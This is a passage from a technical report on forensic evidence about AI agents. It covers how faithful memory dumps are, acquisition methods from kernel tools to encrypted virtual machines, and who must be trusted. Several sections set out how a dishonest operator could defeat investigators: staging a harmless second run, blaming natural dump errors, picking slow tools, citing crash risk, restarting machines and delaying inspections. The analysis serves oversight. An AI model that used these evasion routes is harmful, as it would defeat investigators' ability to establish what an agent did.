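The study of ten students mentioned in the previous section dealt with tampering on a running computer. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2025) call the traces that tampering leaves "second-order traces", or traces of traces, in *Understanding Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering*.

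The students played a man who had downloaded pictures after an email told him they were illegal. They had to make the download appear to come before the email. They had administrator rights and two weeks, but could not edit the disk from outside.

Three students tried to avoid second-order traces by choosing tools that would leave few of them or look innocent. Two did little about them, and one of these wrote that removing them all "would be practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". The other five removed traces of their tampering, then the traces of that removal, and so on. The student who went furthest found each round harder than the last. Mistakes were also common, and one student accidentally overwrote all the unused space on the disk.

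The study was meant to find out how people tamper, and it has no detection rate to compare with the other experiments. Second-order traces would also matter less to an operator, who can edit the disk from outside.

Three of the students decided against changing the email because the mail server might hold a true copy, a worry that would also apply to an operator. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* reports one student's comment that contacting the server could easily reveal a false time of receipt.

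### Staging a run instead of forging a dump

In the memory experiments, most forgers changed somebody else's completed dump. This is a good model of a corrupt police officer, but an operator could instead use the substitution described earlier and hand over an unaltered dump of a second, harmless run.

"Simulate-and-Sweep" is the students' method closest to what an operator would do, but the operator's task is easier. The students had to guess how the suspect's laptop was set up, and their wrong guesses helped expose the forgeries. An operator has the actual machine or can start an identical copy of it. The operator also has little metadata to correct afterwards, which is usually a difficulty for forgers. If the operator sets a virtual machine's clock before the second run, the operating system will write consistent times throughout memory.

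Research on false alibis suggests that staged computer activity can escape detection. *Automated Construction of a False Digital Alibi* (2011) describes how to make a computer produce traces of a person's activity while that person is elsewhere. *The Forensic Analysis of a False Digital Alibi* reports a test in which one team wrote a script that imitated a user and then erased all signs of automation, including itself. Another team ran the script on its own computers and examined them, knowing exactly what the script did. The paper concludes that such an alibi is undetectable.

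That conclusion may be too strong. *Automated Production of Predetermined Digital Evidence* warns that automation can leave unwanted traces, such as remnants of deleted files and entries in system logs. But an alibi forger has to make a program's activity look like a person's, whereas the operator of an AI agent has no automation to hide and only has to make one run of a program look like another run of the same program.

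People who make practice material for examiners also use staging. *TraceGen*, a Forensic Focus talk about software that produces disk images for research and teaching, mentions the limits of inserting traces by hand. The software instead automates a user's actions on a real operating system, because the system produces many of the traces in the background.

The detection rates from the experiments do not apply to a staged dump, because analysts caught forgeries by finding inconsistencies, and a well-staged dump may contain no more of them than an honest one. If an examiner cannot distinguish staged dumps from honest ones, a verdict of "original" is equally likely for both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the verdict does not change the odds that the dump was staged.

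An investigator will not usually know which method a dishonest operator would choose. Suppose staging and editing seem equally likely. The examiner says "original" for 91.3% of staged dumps and 17.6% of edited ones, or 54.4% of false dumps overall. An "original" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that a dump is genuine by about 1.7 (91.3% divided by 54.4%). A starting probability of 50% would rise to 63%, compared with 84% if editing were the only possibility. A starting probability of 10% would rise to only about 16%.

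These figures assume that staged dumps are as convincing as real ones, but no one seems to have tested this experimentally for AI agents. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 publications on obstructing digital forensics, from a search that ended in July 2024. Only six were about memory, and none were about investigating AI systems.

Staging would be relatively simple for an agent on one laptop, but on a busy server the operator would have to reproduce everything else the machine was doing at the time, such as other customers' sessions, or explain why it is missing. The second dump also has to agree with any evidence investigators already have, such as an earlier backup or a recording of network traffic.

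Records held outside the machine are probably the biggest obstacle to forgery. Castiglione and colleagues point out that automated internet activity leaves traces on the servers it contacts, and investigators may treat those servers as trustworthy third parties. These traces can help someone who prepares an alibi in advance, because the servers record the staged activity as it happens. But an operator who stages a run after the harm gets records with the wrong date. If the agent sent a spreadsheet to a web service on Monday, a harmless run on Thursday does not remove Monday's entry from the service's log.

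The operator also needs a chance to make the substitution. If investigators arrive without warning and copy the running machine's memory themselves, the operator may have no time to stage anything, but might still control the copying software.

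## Measurements of how faithful memory dumps are

A memory dump can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Copying takes minutes or hours, and the machine usually keeps running in the meantime, so some pages in the dump are older than others. Log files on a disk that investigators have removed from the machine don't have this problem, because the disk does not change while they copy it. Investigators should know how accurate an untampered dump is before they ask who might have falsified one.

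### What counts as a faithful copy

Vömel and Freiling (2012) formally defined three criteria for a good dump in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*. Pagani, Fedorov and Balzarotti (2019) added time consistency in *Introducing the Temporal Dimension to Memory Forensics*. In the table, *m(r, t)* is the content of page *r* at time *t*, *v(r)* is the content of that page in the dump, and *t(r)* is the time at which the tool copied it.

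| Criterion | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | *v(r) = m(r, t(r))* for every page | A tool that stores something other than what was in the page |
| Integrity | *v(r) = m(r, τ)* for every page, where *τ* is a moment the investigator chose | Changes after that moment, including those the tool itself causes |
| Atomicity | If the dump contains an effect, it also contains the cause | A result without the action that led to it |
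| Time consistency | There is a single moment *T* for which *v(r) = m(r, T)* for every page | Pages whose contents never existed together |

The condition for integrity comes from *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling, 2022), which slightly relaxes an earlier version. The earlier version did not allow a page to change between *τ* and the copying, even if it changed back. A dump with integrity is always time-consistent, since *τ* can serve as *T*.

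Correctly copied pages are of little use if the dump is not atomic. Suppose an agent program writes a tool call to one page and, a few seconds later, the result to another. If the dump tool copies the first page before the call is written and the second after the result is written, the dump contains a result with no call, even though both pages were copied correctly.

An atomic dump can still be misleading about the order of events when two agents work independently. If one sends an email at 10:00 and the other deletes a file at 10:01, a dump that contains the deletion but not the email can still be atomic, because neither action caused the other. An investigator might then conclude that the deletion came first. Time consistency rules out such a dump. It is also easier to measure than atomicity, which depends on cause and effect, because nobody can list every cause and effect in a real computer.

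Informally, a memory dump is atomic if it shows no sign that the system kept running during the copying. Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues tracked changes in a test program's memory (*As if Time Had Stopped*, 2023). Dumps of frozen systems were always time-consistent for that program's data, while dumps of running systems usually were not.

### Early measurements

*Evaluating atomicity, and integrity of correct memory acquisition methods* (Gruhn and Freiling, 2016) compared 12 tools on a Windows 7 computer with 2 GiB of memory. A test program kept writing a rising counter into its own memory, so the counters in a dump showed when the tool had copied each part. The counters differed by at most 1 in dumps from virtual machines and from tools that restart the computer and read what is left in the memory chips. The worst differences were between 13,000 and 16,000 for tools that run in the kernel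 of a live system.

About a fifth of the kernel-level dumps had inconsistent page tables, which placed a few of the test program's pages in the wrong part of memory. Gruhn and Freiling repeated those measurements until they got a clean dump, so their published figures leave out the worst cases.

For each process, Pagani and colleagues compared the number of entries in the kernel's list of memory areas with the counter the kernel keeps of those areas. The numbers disagreed for every Firefox process, 80% of the malware processes and 78% of the web server processes. Some of these mismatches would be harmless, since a process may have gained a memory area after the dumping tool copied the counter. But the Firefox lists were badly damaged, and none contained an entry for the browser's own code.

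In a separate test, Pagani and colleagues tried to reconstruct which functions a running program had called. They got a correct answer from one of ten dumps. In that dump, the tool happened to copy all the relevant pages within a quarter of a second.

### Ten dumps of a nearly idle computer

Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025) made the most exact measurement so far in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*. They used PANDA, software that records and replays everything a virtual machine does. During the replay, they tracked the kernel's changes to its data structures and noted when the dumping tool copied each page. They could then compare each structure in the dump with what had been in memory.

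The machine ran Ubuntu Linux with 4 GiB of memory. Oliveri and Balzarotti opened ordinary office programs, including Firefox, LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird, and left the machine alone for half an hour. Without pausing the machine, they then copied its memory to an emulated USB drive with LiME, a common Linux tool. They did this ten times. Copying took 9.2 minutes on average and 17 minutes at most.

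A process record, S, might contain the address of another record, D, which lists the process's open files. The two records are on different pages, so the tool copies them at different times, which can make the dump inconsistent. Oliveri and Balzarotti distinguish five types of inconsistency.

| Type | What happens | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool copies S. The kernel then discards D and reuses the space before the tool gets there. | S leads to unrelated data, and D is lost |
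| 2 | The tool copies the page where D will later be. The kernel then creates S and D, and the tool copies S. | S leads to whatever was there before D |
| 3 | The tool copies S, the kernel changes D, and the tool copies D. | An older process record with a newer list of files |
| 4 | The tool copies D, the kernel changes D, and the tool copies S. | A newer process record with an older list of files |
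| 5 | A single record lies across two pages, and the kernel changes it after the tool has copied only one of them. | A record that is part old and part new |

When S leads to unrelated data, software could in principle detect the mismatch, but it could not restore the missing data. An outdated list of files is harder to detect because it still looks valid, and Oliveri and Balzarotti know of no way to detect such errors automatically. They found no records of the fifth type, because few records are large enough to need two pages.

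All ten dumps had errors in their page tables, the tables that show which process a page belongs to. The number of errors ranged from 3 to 569, and the slowest dump had the most. Six dumps had errors in the kernel's page tables, which every process shares. Errors in a process's private tables affected 770 KiB of its memory on average, and almost 65 MiB in one case.

Oliveri and Balzarotti also checked 17 types of kernel record that Volatility, a popular analysis program, relies on. Each dump had roughly 2,000 to 21,000 inconsistencies in these records. Process records were the most affected, at 22.6%. An analyst could see a process with fewer privileges than it had, or miss some of its open files. Some other types of record had no inconsistencies.

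The paper says that following an address in a process record has roughly a one in four chance of leading to outdated information. That seems too high, because 22.6% is the share of records with at least one affected field, so the average chance per field must be lower.

The share of dumps found to contain errors rose from a fifth in 2016 to all of them in 2025, probably because measurement improved, not because tools got worse. Gruhn and Freiling noticed only errors that interfered with their analysis, whereas Oliveri and Balzarotti could detect every change to the records they tracked. A 2024 experiment by Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling falls in between. It found inconsistencies in almost half of the Linux dumps that could be analysed, according to *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026).

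Oliveri and Balzarotti consider their figures a lower limit, since real machines have more memory, more processor cores and heavier workloads. But their tool copied only about 8 MB per second on average, while the USB disk in the 2016 test could accept 90 MB per second. Faster copying leaves less time for memory to change, so a small physical computer might produce a better dump than these ten, though a large, busy server probably would not.

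### Memory that appears to belong to the wrong process

In two of the ten dumps, the page tables of one process pointed to those of another. In the slowest dump, LibreOffice and Thunderbird appeared to own pages that actually belonged to the program that manages the graphical desktop.

The same error could make the wrong agent appear responsible for a tool call. Suppose a company runs an invoicing agent and a customer service agent as separate processes on one server. The copying tool saves the upper part of the invoicing agent's page tables. Before the tool copies the lower part, the kernel frees one of the tables there and reuses its space for the customer service agent's page tables. In the dump, some of the customer service agent's memory then appears to belong to the invoicing agent. If that memory contains a call that deleted a customer's account, the analysis software lists the call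 under the invoicing agent.

An analyst might notice data from the desktop manager in an email program's memory. Two agents that run the same software would be much harder to tell apart, because their memory has the same layout and much of the same text. A session number or account name on the same page as the call would identify the agent more reliably, since the tool copies each page in one step. The memory of the program that carried out the call might also show who requested it.

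Finding data in a dump is much easier than establishing whose it was. In *A scenario-based quality assessment of memory acquisition tools and its investigative implications*, Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues (2025) made 1,600 dumps of a running Windows 10 virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. They used four common tools and looked for something different in each of four scenarios.

When the task was to find a running program, software that followed the kernel's process list succeeded in 355 of 400 dumps, and software that searched the whole dump for the typical pattern of a process record succeeded in all 400. A similar search recovered an encryption key from 399 of 400. The search found a record of an open picture in fewer than half the dumps from three of the tools, but in 99 of 100 from the slowest tool, whose dumps had the most inconsistencies. Rzepka and colleagues could not explain this.

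These results are better than the number of inconsistencies might suggest. Pattern searching works well because it does not depend on the kernel's lists and tables. Rzepka and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, it gives no context for what it finds. A search might well recover the text of a tool call from an inconsistent dump without showing which process made it.

### Copying a server with 2 TB of memory

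The machines in these experiments had 8 GB of memory or less. Copying the memory of a 2 TB server would take a little over half an hour at 1 GB per second, an assumed speed close to the limit of a 10-gigabit network connection.

*2,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes*

At 90 MB per second, the speed of the USB disk in the 2016 test, the same copy would take more than six hours.

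Oliveri and Balzarotti found that an idle Linux kernel on a 4 GiB machine wrote 8,804 MiB to memory per minute, or about 9.2 GB. At that rate, the kernel would write about 310 GB during the 33 minutes and 3.4 TB during the six hours, which is more than the server's entire memory. Much of this goes to the same places repeatedly. In one minute, the kernel wrote to about 129,000 different pages, or 12% of the machine's memory. These figures exclude writes by ordinary programs, and a server full of working agents would be far from idle.

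The delay between copying related pages matters more than the total copying time. In the Linux tests, an address and the data it led to were 1,120 MiB apart on average, or 27% of the machine's memory. If the proportion were the same on the large server, the tool would copy the two about nine minutes apart, long enough for an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds to make about 55 calls. The kernel may keep related data closer together than this, but Oliveri and Balzarotti expect inconsistencies to increase with memory size.

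Copying also changes memory. While LiME was running on a 4 GiB machine, the kernel wrote to about 55% of all pages. With AVML, a Microsoft tool that works outside the kernel, it wrote to 76%. The kernel probably takes much of this space from unused memory, where data from finished programs can survive for a while. If an agent stopped before the investigators arrived, copying the machine's memory could destroy the data the agent had left there.

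How faithful a memory dump is depends heavily on where it is sent. On a machine with 1 GiB of memory, saving the dump to a disk in the usual way made the kernel write to about 95% of pages. Sending it over a network affected only 488 of 262,144 pages, but took 2.7 times as long as saving to the fastest disk.

### How practitioners check their dumps

*I Guess it is Correct* (Rzepka, Mader and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 people who copy and analyse memory for a living or for research. Eighteen had done so in incident response, which deals with intrusions as they happen, and 14 in law enforcement. Half had at least eight years' experience, but memory typically took up only about 5% of their working time.

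Most participants used software that runs on the live machine, the method that produces inconsistent dumps. WinPmem was the most common tool, with 14 users, followed by FTK Imager with eight. The next most common method was copying a virtual machine from outside. Very few participants used special hardware or restarted the computer to read its memory.

Many participants worried that copying memory would crash the machine. One called this "often an unacceptable risk" for physical systems in active use. Rzepka and colleagues know of no research into how often software tools cause crashes, and noticed no such instability when making the 1,600 dumps. An operator could cite the risk of a crash to refuse investigators access to a working server, and there is little data to answer that objection.

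When asked how they check that a dump is correct, the survey's participants most often said they assume it is. "If the memory can be parsed, it's probably okay," one wrote. Others looked for processes they knew were running, or compared the dump with the disk. Some ran a second analysis program on the same dump, which cannot reveal errors from the copying itself. Participants rarely copied memory more than once in the same case.

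Fifteen of the 31 participants said they had found implausible information in a dump. The other 16 said they never had, which the researchers find hard to believe given how common inconsistencies are. These 16 may have seen outdated but plausible data without realizing it.

The tools give little help in judging whether a dump is accurate. In the earlier comparison, Rzepka and colleagues found that none of the four tools reported errors during copying, and that NIST had not yet published test results for any memory-copying tools. The survey was small and recruited people partly through personal contacts, so the exact proportions may not apply to the whole profession. Rzepka and colleagues conclude from the survey that assuming dumps are correct weakens them as evidence in court, and that they are more useful for responding quickly to an attack.

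### Natural errors and suspected tampering

Analysts in the forgery experiments looked for contradictions, but dumps that no one has tampered with also contain them. An examiner could therefore mistake a natural error for tampering, or tampering for a natural error.

Oliveri and Balzarotti warn that misplaced pages can make it look as if someone had injected code from one process into another. Automatic checks are also prone to false alarms. When Chudasama and colleagues applied a set of malware rules to supposedly clean Windows dumps, the rules flagged every one. The cause could be legitimate software that behaves like malware, an unnoticed infection, or copying errors, but the researchers could not tell how much each contributed.

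People seem to do better, at least with small machines. In the two experiments with forged memory, analysts mistook only 8 of 104 original dumps for forgeries. Those dumps came from laptops, and a dump from a server that takes half an hour to copy would probably contain more contradictions for analysts to explain.

A dishonest operator can take advantage of natural errors. If an examiner finds a contradiction in a forged dump, the operator can blame the copying, and the measurements make that excuse believable. An operator who makes the dump can also choose a slow tool, which will produce more inconsistencies and make a forged one less conspicuous. Natural errors can also hide an attack when nobody has tampered with the dump. In one of the ten Linux dumps, some of the kernel's records of a process's memory areas had errors in both of the structures that link them. Oliveri and Balzarotti note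 that an analyst could then miss a library that a malicious process had injected.

An operator can also use natural errors to dispute an honest dump. Rzepka and colleagues mention that a legal challenge could cite incomplete process lists or claim that the tool altered the data. Ottmann and colleagues knew of no published research on whether inconsistencies can make a dump show incriminating evidence that was never in memory. The misplaced pages in the Linux dumps are a similar problem, since real data appeared under the wrong process. The possibility of such misplacement is a serious objection if the only evidence against an agent is a tool call in its address space.

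The tool saves each page in one step, so the delay between pages cannot explain a contradiction between two pieces of data on the same page. If the reversed ports in one of the student forgeries were on a single page, for example, the delay could not have caused that error. The kernel might have been halfway through updating a record, but Pagani and colleagues point out that this can affect only a few records at any one time.

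The order of copying provides another test. Almost all tools start at the lowest memory address and work upwards, so the copies of pages at higher addresses should be newer. If the kernel changes two pages at almost the same time, copying in this order could not capture the new version of the lower page and the old version of the higher one. This reasoning fails if the tool uses a different order, as Rzepka and colleagues suspect the slowest tool in their comparison does. Pagani and colleagues modified LiME to record when it copied each page, which would show the order, but Oliveri and Balzarotti report that the modified tool does not work with current versions of Linux.

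An atomic memory dump would rule out copying as the cause of a contradiction. The usual way to get such a dump is to pause a virtual machine, but on an operator's own server, the operator controls the software that pauses the virtual machine.

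## Who must be trusted when memory is copied

*A universal taxonomy and survey of forensic memory acquisition techniques* (Latzo, Palutke and Freiling, 2019) sorts methods of copying memory by how deep in the machine they work. On an ordinary PC or server, the levels from top to bottom are applications, the kernel, the hypervisor, a special management mode of the processor, and devices (Latzo, 2021, in the talk *Leveraging Intel DCI for Memory Forensics*). Each level can read the memory of the levels above it.

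A method of copying memory is reliable only if its own level of the system and everything beneath it can be trusted. Palutke concludes in *Countering Anti-Forensics with Virtualization Technology* that malicious software can subvert most methods.

### A tool inside the operating system

A copying program must first find out which physical addresses lead to RAM and which lead to devices, because reading a device's addresses can crash the machine. It then maps each page of RAM into its own address space, reads it, and writes the contents to a disk or sends them over the network. Most programs rely on the operating system at every step.

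Stüttgen and Cohen (2013) tested a representative sample of commercial and free tools and found that very simple countermeasures defeated them. Stüttgen's doctoral thesis, *On the Viability of Memory Forensics in Compromised Environments*, covers 12 popular tools for Windows, Linux and Mac OS X. All 12 were vulnerable because they relied on the operating system to find and map memory.

To remedy this, Stüttgen and Cohen built a tool that does both jobs without the operating system. It gets the device addresses from the hardware that connects devices to the processor, and it writes its own page table entries. Stüttgen added the technique to several open-source tools, including the widely used WinPmem.

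This makes deception harder, but the tool still runs on the suspect machine. Carrier and Grand (2004), in *A hardware-based memory acquisition procedure for digital investigations*, argued that no software method can avoid the kernel, which decides when each program runs and handles all data on its way to storage. Stüttgen and Cohen's method finds and maps memory without the kernel, but it does not address the kernel's control over when the tool runs or over the data on its way to storage. They describe their method only as more difficult to subvert, and go on to consider more advanced attacks on it.

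An ordinary tool should be good enough if the suspect is an AI agent with ordinary user rights, but not if the suspect is the operator.

### A snapshot from the hypervisor

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file, which avoids the copying errors described in the previous section. Rzepka and colleagues recommend trying this first whenever the machine is virtual. One participant in their survey agreed that a paused virtual machine would be ideal but called the hope of finding one "wishful thinking".

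The investigator also needs access to the host, the physical machine that runs the hypervisor. Sentanoe, Dangl and Reiser (2022) note in *KVMIveggur* that reading a virtual machine from outside usually requires highly privileged access to the host. On an operator's own server, the operator has that access and decides who else gets it. The operator could also use it to change the memory before saving it, or to change the file afterwards. Carrier and Grand counted virtual machine software as trusted, but they were considering an attacker inside the virtual machine.

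The cleanest dump therefore comes from software that the suspect controls. Investigators could run their own tool inside the virtual machine and accept a messier dump, but they would gain little independence, because the tool would still run on the operator's hypervisor. Comparing two snapshots of the same paused machine doesn't help either, because a match shows only that the hypervisor supplied the same data twice.

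If the developer rents the virtual machine from a cloud provider, the provider controls the hypervisor. The developer, much like an intruder with administrator rights, can then change the guest system but not the layer below it. A snapshot from the provider could be an independent source if the provider has no stake in the case and does not warn the developer.

### Management controllers, expansion cards and debug ports

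Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Frazelle's *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller* compares it to a brain stem, with the main processor as the brain. A controller that can reach main memory could copy it without help from the operating system, though the copy would be atomic only if something also halted the processor. Lee, Park and Shin's *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities* notes that privileged access to hardware has made these controllers attractive targets. Anyone relying on the copy must trust the controller's firmware, and the operator administers the controller on its own server.

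Carrier and Grand designed an expansion card to be hard for an intruder to tamper with. A company would install it in an important server before anything goes wrong. The card tests itself when the server starts and then stays disconnected from the PCI bus, which links expansion cards to the rest of the machine. Its program is in read-only memory, so nobody can rewrite it through the bus.

When someone presses a switch on the back, the card connects to the bus and, if possible, halts the processor. It then copies memory to an external drive by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read RAM without going through the processor. The card logs the copying and can compute a hash as it goes. The processor then resumes.

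The prototype, Tribble, was much less complete. It had no switch or external drive, and the computer could detect it from the start. Carrier and Grand used it to copy the 256 MB of memory in a Windows 2000 computer over a slow serial line. Other programs kept running, so the copy did not capture memory at a single moment. They had typed a sentence into Notepad beforehand, and they found it both in this copy and in one made with ordinary software. Individual pages read both ways also matched, though many contained only zeros. The computer froze when the card read part of the area reserved for video memory and firmware, so they had to skip some of that area. They left open whether a computer could be halted and resumed without harm.

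The card was designed for intrusion victims with physically secure server rooms. An operator under investigation can remove the card or never press the switch, and Rutkowska demonstrated in 2007 that the main board can give such a card false data. For less secure places, Carrier and Grand suggest replacing the switch with a smartcard or similar device. An outside inspector could hold the smartcard and decide when to copy, but the card would still read the RAM through the operator's main board. Newer machines also restrict DMA, and Segal, Gorelik and colleagues (2025) judge in *UEFI Memory Forensics* that these restrictions largely prevent this kind of copying. A card installed today would probably need the operator to exempt it from them.

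A debug port can halt the processor more reliably. Latzo, Schulze and Freiling (2021), in *Leveraging Intel DCI for Memory Forensics*, copied memory through a feature of Intel processors that lets engineers examine a computer over a special USB cable. No software had to run on the target, and the copying did not change its memory. Unfortunately, the speed was only about 70 KiB per second. They limited their test computer to 1 GiB of RAM, which still took more than four hours, and the computer regularly crashed during copying. At that speed, the 2 TB server from the previous section would take about 323 days:

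*2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 71,680 bytes per second ≈ 27.9 million seconds*

Manufacturers usually disable the port because it bypasses every other protection. To enable it on their machine, Latzo, Schulze and Freiling had to copy the firmware from its chip, change hidden settings and write the modified firmware back. Doing this on an operator's server would require the operator's cooperation before the incident.

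### Reading memory after the power goes off

RAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off. In 2008, researchers cooled memory modules, moved them to another computer and recovered encryption keys from them. This is called a cold boot attack. No software on the original computer is running when the memory is copied, so the copy is atomic, although some bits may have decayed.

Segal and colleagues report that the method has become less effective because newer memory decays faster and scrambles its data. In *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025), Latzo, Hantke and colleagues agree that newer modules are harder to move successfully, but say that scrambling has not proved effective as protection.

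Another option is to leave the modules in place and restart the computer. Latzo, Hantke and colleagues built a copying program into the firmware. After a restart, the investigator opens the firmware's command prompt instead of the operating system, and the program sends the contents of memory over the network. In a test with 2 GiB of memory, about 30 MiB of the copy (1.4%) differed from the contents before the restart. The firmware had overwritten areas near the top and bottom of memory, but the middle was unchanged. The test computer was a virtual machine, so the result does not include any decay in physical chips.

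Some computers erase their memory when they restart, to prevent cold boot attacks. Latzo, Hantke and colleagues suggest that firmware could do this only on normal restarts and leave memory intact when an analyst is present. But if the operator installs the firmware, the operator controls both the erasing and the program that copies the memory.

The table summarizes these methods and one described below, a small program inside an encrypted virtual machine. The last three columns show who could falsify the copy, inferred from who controls each component. No experiment has tested all of these inferences.

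| Method | What must be honest | Is the copy atomic? | Agent with user rights | Intruder with administrator rights | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the operating system | The tool, the kernel and everything below | Usually not | No, unless it exploits a flaw | Yes, though newer tools make it harder | Yes |
| Hypervisor snapshot | The hypervisor and whoever runs the host | Yes, if the virtual machine is paused | No | Only by gaining control of the host | Yes, unless somebody else runs the host |
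| Management controller | The controller's firmware and its administrator | Only if the processor is halted | No | Only by gaining control of the controller | Yes |
| Expansion card with DMA | The card and the main board | Only if the processor is halted | No | Possible but difficult | Yes, even if an outsider controls the card |
| Reading chips after power-off | The person who removes and reads the chips | Yes, apart from decayed bits | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the operator does the reading |
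| Program inside an encrypted virtual machine | The processor, its firmware and the program | Yes, if the rest of the machine is paused | No | Not without help from the host | Yes, unless an outsider has verified the program and controls access to it |

None of these methods protects investigators against a staged run.

### Restarting before the investigators arrive

An operator who knows that investigators are coming may not need to falsify anything, because restarting the machine normally erases the contents of memory. Servers also restart for legitimate reasons such as updates, so this evidence can be lost without bad intentions. One participant in Rzepka and colleagues' survey said that copying memory was very often not feasible because systems had been rebooted or too much time had passed. Another complained of administrators who had already "cleaned" a system and restarted it several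 times.

Unlike a forgery, a restart at least lets investigators know that the earlier memory is gone. The system's start time will usually show that it restarted after the incident. A restart may look suspicious, but it does not show what the agent did.

Investigators can also warn the operator or running programs without meaning to. Some of the survey's participants lacked the administrator rights needed to copy memory, and an investigator without those rights has to ask the operator for access. Segal and colleagues add that taking a snapshot or hibernating Windows can notify running programs beforehand.

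Carrier and Grand expected an outside response team to need at least an hour to arrive, so in their plan an employee would press the card's switch and then unplug the server. This is a good solution for a company that has been attacked, but a company under investigation would be relying on its own employee to preserve the evidence against it.

Unannounced copying at random times would avoid the warning, but it would rarely catch a particular action. Suppose a tool call remains readable in memory for ten minutes. One copy at a random time each day would have about a 0.7% chance of catching it:

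*10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 0.7%*

The investigators would need to start a copy every 20 minutes to have an even chance. A full copy of the 2 TB server would take longer than that, so they would have to copy only selected processes. Random copying is better suited to finding out which software a machine normally runs, because an operator who wanted to hide that would have to keep up the deception all the time.

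### Virtual machines that the host cannot read

Cloud customers with sensitive data often worry that the provider could read it. Confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent this by encrypting their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one widely available design, which treats the hypervisor as an adversary. Intel and Arm have comparable designs.

A separate part of the processor chip manages a different encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor can never access these keys. The chip encrypts data on its way to RAM and decrypts it on the way back. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), AMD's first version of this encryption protected only the secrecy of memory. The second also protected the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, and SEV-SNP added protection against changes to memory.

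With encryption alone, a host that can't read a page of memory could still replace it with an older encrypted copy of the same page. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) lists this among the attacks that SEV-SNP prevents. SEV-SNP blocks changes from outside by using a table, described in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory.

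Encrypted virtual machines also offer attestation, which is a way to prove to someone elsewhere what software they started with. It works roughly as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a digest of its initial code and data.
2. The chip puts the digest in a report and signs it with a key that AMD has certified.
3. The remote party checks the signature and compares the digest with the one for the software it expects.

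The remote party must trust AMD's chip and the firmware that runs on it, but not the hypervisor. AMD published the source code of one version of this firmware in 2023, so outsiders can inspect that version. The protection has had flaws, and Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues showed in *HECKLER* that a malicious hypervisor could break both the secrecy and the integrity of the virtual machines it protects.

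Attestation has a limitation similar to a hash computed at a seizure. It shows what the virtual machine contained when it started, but an intruder may have taken over the operating system since then. Attestation also doesn't show that the run under inspection is the one that caused the harm. An operator could start the same software again in another genuine encrypted machine, which would also pass attestation.

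### Copying memory from inside an encrypted machine

Encryption makes ordinary hypervisor snapshots useless as readable evidence, since the host can save only encrypted data. Schwarz and Rossow (2024), in *00SEVen*, restored a way to examine these machines by putting a small inspection program inside them. (They call it an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into up to four privilege levels. 00SEVen, the inspection program, runs in the most privileged one and moves the operating system to a lower level. It can read all of the operating system's memory, but even an intruder with full control of the kernel cannot read or change 00SEVen's memory. The remote investigator connects to 00SEVen over an encrypted channel. The attestation report includes a digest of the channel's public key, so the investigator can verify that they are communicating with 00SEVen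 and not an imitation.

To get a consistent view of memory, 00SEVen sends the hypervisor a request to pause the operating system. It then changes the saved state of each virtual processor so that the physical processor will not resume it. If the hypervisor has not paused the operating system, the change fails and 00SEVen keeps trying, so the investigator eventually notices that the analysis has stalled.

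Schwarz and Rossow tested 00SEVen with ten kinds of check, such as listing processes and open files. Over a network, the checks took 69 to 204 milliseconds, about 20% longer on average than conventional inspection of an unencrypted machine from its own host. 00SEVen also detected four rootkits, each in less than 0.3 seconds.

Schwarz and Rossow designed 00SEVen to read selected parts of memory, and copying all of it could take much longer. Reading one 4-kilobyte page over the encrypted channel took about 0.16 milliseconds, even with both ends on the same computer. At that rate, copying 4 GiB one page at a time would take nearly three minutes and copying 2 TB about 22 hours, and the operating system would have to stay paused throughout. Larger requests might be faster, but Schwarz and Rossow did not report a full dump.

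Uesugi and Kourai (2026) propose speeding up monitoring by reading related data ahead of time, so that monitoring software outside an encrypted machine does not have to request each piece separately.

00SEVen's protection depends on the host and the intruder not working together. The hypervisor decides when the inspection program runs, so it could delay an inspection while software in the virtual machine removes evidence. Schwarz and Rossow exclude such cooperation from their threat model. They expect long or frequent delays to be noticeable, but say the problem is hard to solve completely on current hardware. A developer who owns the server and also runs the virtual machine controls both the hypervisor and the software that could remove evidence.

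### What physical access still allows

Encryption also prevents an investigator from reading the protected machine's memory with simpler hardware methods, such as an expansion card or a cold boot attack, because the data is encrypted before it reaches the RAM. SEV-SNP does not prevent the server's owner from turning the protected machine off or refusing to run it.

An operator with physical access can also alter the hardware. Segal and colleagues conclude that memory encryption and attestation make tampering harder but cannot guarantee reliable evidence against an adversary who may have modified the hardware, added an implant or interfered with the supply chain. They consider early capture and trust rooted in hardware necessary for full reliability. Schwarz and Rossow assume that the processor is secure and do not cover hardware attacks beyond SEV-SNP's guarantees.

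These assumptions are reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a large provider's data centre. They are much less safe if the suspect owns the building and has had sole access to the server for months. An investigator would have more reason to trust an attestation report from a machine in a data centre the suspect does not own.

Memory protection can also depend on the software developer's choices. Latzo, Schulze and Freiling read the memory of an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area for part of a single program, through the debug port. But this worked only for an enclave in debug mode, and they could not test one built for normal release.

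### When the developer is also the customer

Encrypted virtual machines protect customers from a host they do not trust. In an investigation of an AI developer, the customer may be the suspect and the cloud provider may be the more neutral party. Encryption then prevents the provider from taking a readable snapshot that could have been an independent source.

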